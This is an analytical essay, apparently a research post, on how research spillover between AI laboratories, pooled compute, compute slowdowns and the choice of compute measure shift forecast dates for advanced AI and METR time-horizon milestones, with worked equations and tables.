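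The time a follower takes to match the leader gives some evidence about s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the organisation's publications, includes an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Another entry, from May 2026, puts open models four months behind the best closed ones. Followers can match individual results as quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute.

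A short lag doesn't prove that research spills over, because a rival could also catch up by repeating all of the leader's work itself. A short lag is stronger evidence of spillover when we know how much compute the follower has. The table shows the lag that the ideas equation predicts for a follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's research and training compute, assuming λ/β is 0.95 and effective compute grows 12-fold a year. With full spillover, the follower's software is as good as the leader's, and it trails only because its training runs are smaller.

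| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Lag with no spillover | Lag with full spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 months | 3 months |
| 1/4 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 1/23 | 30 months | 15 months |

The last row uses the ratio of Z.ai's spending on R&D compute to OpenAI's. The average Chinese lag of seven months is consistent with either a follower that has half the leader's compute and learns nothing from anyone, or one that has a quarter of the compute and learns everything.

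Few Chinese companies are likely to have had half the compute of a leading American laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. OpenAI had 1.74 million. A Chinese company with half as much compute as OpenAI would therefore have needed more than 40% of China's total, and China has several large developers. Some spillover more plausibly explains the short lag.

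This argument can't give a precise value for s, because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, the lag is an average over several years, and the chip figures are for the end of 2025. Followers' models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. If so, the true lag is longer, and less spillover is needed to explain it.

It is even less clear how much compute a lab needs to catch up. DeepSeek's smaller training run is only part of the total, which also includes the failed trials and other research that came before it. The published accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai aren't enough to answer the question.

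### How many laboratories could be repeating each other's work

How much research could be duplicated also depends on how many developers are near the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models each year will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Its median scenario has 11 such models in 2030. The conservative scenario has three, because only one or two developers keep investing enough, and the aggressive scenario has 56.

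In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes as it was divided in 2017–2023. Their median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is 14 to 16 models a year that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

If a separate laboratory of equal size had built each of the 11 models in Epoch AI's median scenario, the difference between no sharing and full sharing would be 11 months instead of seven. It would be five months with three laboratories and 18 months with 56. These are upper limits, because one company can release several models and a model with a tenth of the leader's compute probably has less research behind it. The counts also don't measure how much the developers' research overlaps.

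Epoch AI expects the number of near-frontier models to grow by 11% a year. If every additional model came from a new lab of the same size that shared all its work, software efficiency would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of threefold. New labs are therefore unlikely to change the growth rate much unless the aggressive scenario comes true.

Kumar and Manning's data also show how much training compute companies spread across separate models. In 2023 the largest run, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the notable models in their data used 1.35 × 10^26. With all of that compute, a single project could have done a training run 2.7 times as large as Gemini Ultra's. At 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, that is a gain of about five months.

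### What one pooled project could train

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could do if the government combined private companies' chips in one project. They assumed that spending would reach a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or the Apollo programme's. At Apollo's peak, that share was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. The project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 and use them for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That would be about 500 times larger than the largest run when they wrote, and about two years ahead of the trend.

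Combining rival projects accounts for only part of the two years. Berg and Ho also calculated that if the pooled project used the same share of its chips for its largest run as companies already do, that run would be four to five times larger, putting compute about one year ahead. A more recent comparison gives a slightly smaller factor of 3.5, the ratio of the five frontier laboratories' combined chips to OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

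The one-year gain applies to reaching a given number of FLOP. It is smaller in a forecast of transformative AI that includes software progress, which would have raised effective compute during that year anyway. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a run 4.5 times as large saves ln 4.5 ÷ ln 12 years, or about seven months.

Berg and Ho didn't estimate how pooling would affect research, but the five-laboratory example gives a range. Pooling would add nothing to useful research input if all research already spilled over between laboratories. It would eventually add about two months if half did and seven months if none did. The larger run and better software together would bring the project forward by seven to 15 months. The low end comes entirely from the larger run, so a large gain from pooling would not prove that laboratories had been wasting their research.

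The research part of the gain would also come late. At λ = 0.6, a sudden move from no sharing to full sharing produces a little over half of its eventual gain in software efficiency within a year. Berg and Ho add that very large runs need trial runs first, and that GPT-4.5 took longer and more human effort than expected. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it could also cut off the project's chip supply. Berg and Ho were not predicting or recommending such a project.

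### When parallel work is useful

Separate laboratories may try different research directions. If each direction has a 30% chance of working, five laboratories that each pick a different one have an 83% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7^5). If they all pick the same direction and it is a dead end, they all fail.

A pooled project could also divide its chips among five research directions, so the case for separate laboratories is that five independent managements would choose more varied directions than one. Competition can reduce that variety, since companies have a strong incentive to copy their most successful rival, as DeepSeek's quick match of o1 suggests.

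Laboratories could also share the expensive basic work and still choose different research directions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of countries it calls "bridge powers" pool pre-training and R&D, then concentrate on promising areas where they don't need to match the scale of other developers. This would reduce duplication among the members and make their research less like that of the frontier companies, although the proposal is not evidence that such a group could reach the frontier.

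Repeating an experiment can also be worthwhile, because trials often give the wrong answer. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposed improvements work, and a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, about the rate for small models in *DataDecide*. Then 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones pass. If a second laboratory independently tests those 32, about 13 of the good ideas and three of the bad pass again, so the share of approved ideas that work rises from 50% to 80%. A formula that counts the second round as pure duplication gives it no value. But repetition is mostly wasted when laboratories keep their results secret, because they benefit only if they can compare them.

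Progress also depends less on any one laboratory when there are several. If all research were pooled in a single project, progress at the frontier would stop whenever that project did. When OpenAI paused some of its training runs in 2026, its rivals could carry on. If one of five equal laboratories stops all research and s is 0.5, the useful input of each of the others falls from 3E to 2.5E. At λ = 0.6, their software progress initially slows by about 10%.

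A pause of several months could therefore cancel much of what a pooled project had gained by combining its members' chips, though the project could keep adding chips during the pause. Separate laboratories offer less protection against a halt in research if they all stop for the same reason, such as a government order or a safety problem that affects every frontier model. People who want a pause to slow the whole field would see rivals' continued work as a drawback.

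## How the choice of count moves the forecast date

Published medians can't show how far the choice of count moves a date, because forecasters also disagree about the target, the requirement and the software trend. Cotra's 2020 median was 2050 for AI that would transform the economy, while Kokotajlo's August 2026 median was November 2027 for AI that could replace one company's coding staff. She based her requirement on the brain, and he based his on coding uplift. She also assumed much slower software progress, which alone shifted the date by eight years in the medium-horizon example.

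*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists related weaknesses of compute-based models. Forecasters assume, without demonstrating it, that brain-equivalent compute would produce general intelligence, and they struggle to predict software progress when companies keep their techniques private.

Changing one input at a time in a single model works better. Epoch AI's website for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model lets users do this and includes a rough analysis of which inputs matter most. But the choice of what to count is built into the model's equations, so users can't change a setting to count one laboratory's research instead of the world's.

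### One requirement, several dates

Suppose that everyone agrees on the target, and that reaching it takes 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. The largest run grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold:

years to wait = ln 10,000 ÷ ln(4 × 3) = 9.21 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 3.7

The growth rates are round numbers but close to recent estimates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses threefold for software, 3.5-fold for the cost of a frontier training run and 1.37-fold for performance per dollar. Multiplying the last two gives 4.8-fold growth in training compute, which would bring the date forward by three months.

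The choice of count makes little difference while growth is steady. A forecaster who used the growth of the world's chips (threefold) instead of the largest run's would get 4.2 years, and one who used the long-run trend in training runs (fivefold) would get 3.4.

Now suppose the growth of compute halves at every laboratory, starting today. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this means compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, so it takes two years to grow as much as it used to in one. If software efficiency still triples each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the wait is 5.1 years. If software progress depends on experiment compute, its growth eventually halves too, from threefold to 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 3.5-fold a year, and the wait is 7.4 years.

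A forecaster who counts only the largest training run and projects software progress from its past trend over time expects a delay of 1.4 years, while one who also counts the compute used for experiments expects 3.7 years. The table lists the two kinds of compute separately.

| What slows, at every laboratory | Software follows the calendar | Software follows experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
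| The largest run only | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Experiments only | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Both | 5.1 | 7.4 |

The 7.4-year wait is slightly too long, because software efficiency takes time to slow down. In the ideas equation, the speed of that adjustment depends on λ. With the adjustment included, the wait is 7.0 years if λ is 1, 6.7 years at Forethought's value of 0.6, and 6.0 years at the economists' average of 0.2. At 0.2, software adjusts so slowly that the calendar trend is more accurate than the long-run formula.

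The gap between the two methods also depends on how far away the target is and when the slowdown begins. If effective compute had to rise a millionfold, the wait would be 5.6 years without a slowdown, 7.7 with a fixed software trend and 11.1 with software that slows. If the slowdown began two years from now, the 10,000-fold target would be only 0.7 years late with the fixed trend and 1.7 with software that slows, because most of the growth would already have happened.

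Laboratories could recover some of the delay by training for longer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives a formula for the longest run worth doing. A shorter run that starts later would overtake any run beyond that limit by using better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. The limit is one year divided by the sum of the logarithmic growth rates, or about 4.5 months at the growth rates in that paper. In the worked example it is 4.8 months before the slowdown and 9.7 months afterwards if software slows too. Doubling the length of a run on the same chips doubles its training compute, a one-time gain equal to almost seven months of growth at the slower rate. A count of the world's chips would not change, but the chips in the longer run would be unavailable for experiments until it finished.

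### When only one laboratory slows

A company might slow down on its own because it runs short of money or pauses its training. Take five equal laboratories and let one of them drop to twofold growth in compute while the rest continue at fourfold. The wait for the slow laboratory to reach the target depends on how much of its rivals' research spills over to it:

| Spillover fraction | Wait for the laboratory that slowed |
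|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 years |
| 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.2 |

Even a spillover of a tenth removes most of the extra delay, because rivals' research keeps quadrupling and soon far exceeds the laboratory's own. The result is close to the 5.1 years given by a fixed software trend. A calendar trend is therefore a reasonable approximation when one laboratory slows while the rest of the industry keeps growing, but a bad one when the whole industry slows.

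These dates are for the slow laboratory, but most forecasts are about when the first laboratory will reach the target. If half of research spills over, each of the four rivals reaches the target about three weeks later than it otherwise would. A forecaster who follows one company's research compute could therefore expect a delay of several years, even though a different company gets there first and is hardly delayed.

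### Comparing a single run with an industry total

A mistake about units can move the forecast date as much as a real slowdown can. Suppose the largest run today uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's. The target is then a run of 5 × 10^30 FLOP at today's efficiency. The AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^29 operations a year, roughly 400 times as many as the largest run uses.

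If a forecaster compares the target with this total, the gap is only 25-fold and closes in 1.3 years. The date has moved forward by 2.4 years for no reason, since nobody has trained a bigger model. Smaller totals cause smaller errors:

| Total used in place of the largest run | Multiple of the largest run | Date too early by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute for a year | 22 | 1.2 years |
| All OpenAI's compute for a year | 44 | 1.5 |
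| Five frontier laboratories' compute for a year | 150 | 2.0 |
| All operating AI chips for a year | 400 | 2.4 |

The error is larger when effective compute grows more slowly. If it grew only 3.5-fold a year, mistaking the world total for the largest run would make the forecast date 4.8 years earlier.

A forecaster can still use the industry total by multiplying the requirement by 400 as well, or by estimating the largest run's share of the total, which is safer because that share changes. GATE's assumption of a single worldwide training run is a milder version of the same mistake. It shifts the forecast date by about six months in the first example of five laboratories if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

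### Time horizon when compute slows

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues applied the calculation in which software slows along with compute to OpenAI's own figures. Their target is a time horizon, so they needed an equation that converts effective compute into task length. They write time horizon as Y = F(A × C), where F can be any smooth function, and combine it with the ideas equation. After the adjustment period, this gives:

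growth rate of Y = γ × [gC + (λ/β) × gE]

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and software stays the same. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the equation becomes:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Time horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates in the past, so γ must have been constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of time horizon.

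Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95. At those values, fourfold growth in R&D compute would double time horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019–2025. The forecast doesn't depend on either estimate, because they multiply future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

Because both trends have been steady, they can't show whether compute caused the software progress or whether software would have improved at the same rate anyway. With the same values, a model in which software improves at a fixed rate regardless of compute fits the same history, but it predicts that halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizon by 26%, about half the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues predict. Their result depends on the ideas equation describing the role of experiments correctly, which they treat as an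 assumption.

The compute series comes from OpenAI's tax filings as a non-profit and from Epoch AI's data. It runs from 2018 to 2025 and covers training and experiments but excludes serving users, which is set at zero for 2018 and 2022. Converting dollars into FLOP required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how busy they were and what they cost. Because the forecast uses only growth rates, an error would matter only if it changed over time.

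### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

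Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own level. The slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after those differences in level. The trend flattened for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so the largest ones had too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with Hoffmann's scaling law, the share of variation explained rose to 95% and some of the flattening disappeared.

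The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, which is good support for the link between training compute and time horizon. But the families had fixed algorithms by design, so the test doesn't measure whether more experiments produce better algorithms. The link between experiments and algorithms accounts for the difference between 5.1 and 7.4 years in the worked example.

Whitfill and colleagues also used the slope to estimate software progress at 3.5-fold a year, by subtracting the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute that METR's time horizons imply. The estimate has the advantage of including post-training, but its 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

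### Delays under OpenAI's projected spending

For future compute, they used OpenAI's own projection of its spending to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and held growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They assumed the compute a dollar buys would keep rising as it had since 2018. Projected compute stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

On the old trend, AI systems would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% success, in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. The slowdown delays the forecast date by about two years for one-week tasks and by seven years for one-month tasks at 80% success.

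The later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after 2028. If progress ran at half speed from 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would be one year late and one due in 2033 would be five years late. AI systems reach a given task length at 80% success well after they reach it at 50%, so more of the growth needed to meet the stricter standard falls in the slow period. The four-year delay for one-month tasks implies that growth falls to well under half its old rate.

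The slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could add years to the forecast delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, the fit improved a little, to 97%, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. That five-year change is bigger than any difference between counts in the worked example, and it depends on a few large models from two families. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling, and an upper bound if returns are rising.

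Lead times are another reason, besides OpenAI's plan, to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a laboratory has to wait for each size of investment. Renting less than $30 million of chips takes almost no time, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10–30 billion one takes two to three. At about $300 billion, the industry needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. A single laboratory can avoid the wait by renting a rival's data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

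### When training and experiments grow apart

Whitfill and colleagues give a correction for the case in which training and experiments don't keep constant shares of R&D compute. Write sC and sE for the two shares. The main equation then needs an extra term inside the brackets:

growth rate of Y = γ × [(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute + (sE − (λ/β) × sC) × (gC − gE)]

The term is zero if training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. It is also zero if sE equals λ/β times sC, which means a nearly even split between experiments and training when λ/β is 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. The second is hard to accept, because in their test of falling returns they put training at a tenth of R&D compute, following Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. With that split, the first part of the term is about 0.8, so the correction depends almost entirely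 on the difference in growth rates.

In one example, training starts at a tenth of R&D compute and grows fivefold a year, while experiments grow threefold. With λ/β at 0.95, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and reaches the 10,000-fold target in 3.5 years. A forecaster who used total R&D compute for both inputs would get 3.9 years, and one who used the largest run for both would get 2.9. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that the R&D total is the more accurate of the two. In this example it is, but its error is only about two months smaller.

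If compute for experiments grows faster than compute for training, the errors reverse, and the R&D total gives a date that is too early while the largest run gives one that is too late.

### AI systems as researchers

The model's only research input is experiment compute, so even a million extra AI researchers would not change its forecast. Whitfill and colleagues say the model is accurate only until a self-sustaining acceleration in software begins, if one does.

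METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI may already be breaking the link between compute and progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the study's main measurement, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

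The proportional model could explain the change only by faster growth in experiment compute. Suppose training and experiment compute had both been growing fourfold a year, and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. For progress to become 1.9 times as fast while training compute kept growing fourfold, experiment compute would have had to grow about fiftyfold a year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025.

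The evidence comes from one company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chips may also still limit progress. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's progress had less than doubled. Staff may have overestimated their own gains, or faster work may have left them waiting for experiments to finish.

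In the worked example, an AI contribution of this kind could outweigh the slowdown. If compute growth halved but AI doubled the logarithmic growth rate of software, from threefold a year to ninefold, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year. The target would then be 3.2 years away, six months sooner than with neither the slowdown nor the AI contribution.

### Newer spending plans

OpenAI has since raised its plans. The headline of the report that Whitfill and colleagues used put the company's computing costs at $350 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a $600 billion target that OpenAI gave investors in February 2026 and the July figure of $856 billion. These totals may not cover the same years or costs, so their ratio can't simply go into the model.

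The July plan still implies a slowdown. Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and spending rises from $50 billion at a constant rate, it grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.37-fold a year, compute grows a little over twofold a year, compared with about fourfold in recent years. The February target gives almost exactly twofold growth, as in the worked example.

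The effect of the higher plan depends on which compute is counted. If every laboratory followed OpenAI's path, raising the plan from $600 billion to $856 billion would mean reaching the 10,000-fold target four months earlier with a fixed software trend, and 14 months earlier if software progress follows experiments.

OpenAI may not be able to carry out the plan. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says the company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but is on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March. The totals also include compute for serving users, and they don't show in which year growth slows, though the delays depend most on that year.

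### Newer time horizons

The time-horizon data have changed more than the spending plans. METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

AI systems can also complete longer tasks now. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. The next table extrapolates from these figures, assuming no slowdown and a working month of 167 hours.

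| One-month tasks | Doublings still needed | At seven months each | At 131 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 80% success | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2028 |

Whitfill and colleagues' trend line put the first milestone in 2029. If AI systems now reach it in 2027 or early 2028, a slowdown that starts in 2028 barely affects the date, and most of the four-year delay disappears. The 80% milestone still falls after 2028 in both columns. If horizon growth halved at the start of 2028, that milestone would arrive about two years late on the slower trend and eight months late on the faster one.

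The starting point is uncertain, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or eight months at the old rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

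Even an 80% horizon may be too lenient for work that people want to hand over completely. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. If Naam is right that AI's progress on real work is falling further behind METR's chart, the dates in the table are too early for practical work, and a compute slowdown has more time to delay the stricter milestones.

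### What moves the date under each count

Each count responds to different news. The delays and gains in the table assume that the forecaster has matched the requirement to the count.

| Count | What brings the date forward | What delays it | What it cannot register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | More chips in one project; longer runs; pooled data centres | Shortage of money for one run; two to three years to build a very large data centre; delays in moving data between chips | Cuts to experiments; changes in how much laboratories share; better answers from test-time compute |
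| Industry aggregate | New chip factories; cheaper chips; AI that enlarges the economy and pays for more chips | Four to five years to build a leading-edge factory; shortages of memory and packaging | Which laboratory has the chips; whether one laboratory slows; how much research rivals repeat |
| One laboratory's R&D compute | Chips moved from serving users to research; a larger share of the world's chips | A slower research budget; useful trials that grow with the largest run | Rivals' research and rivals' earlier arrival; better choice of experiments; AI researchers who need few extra chips |
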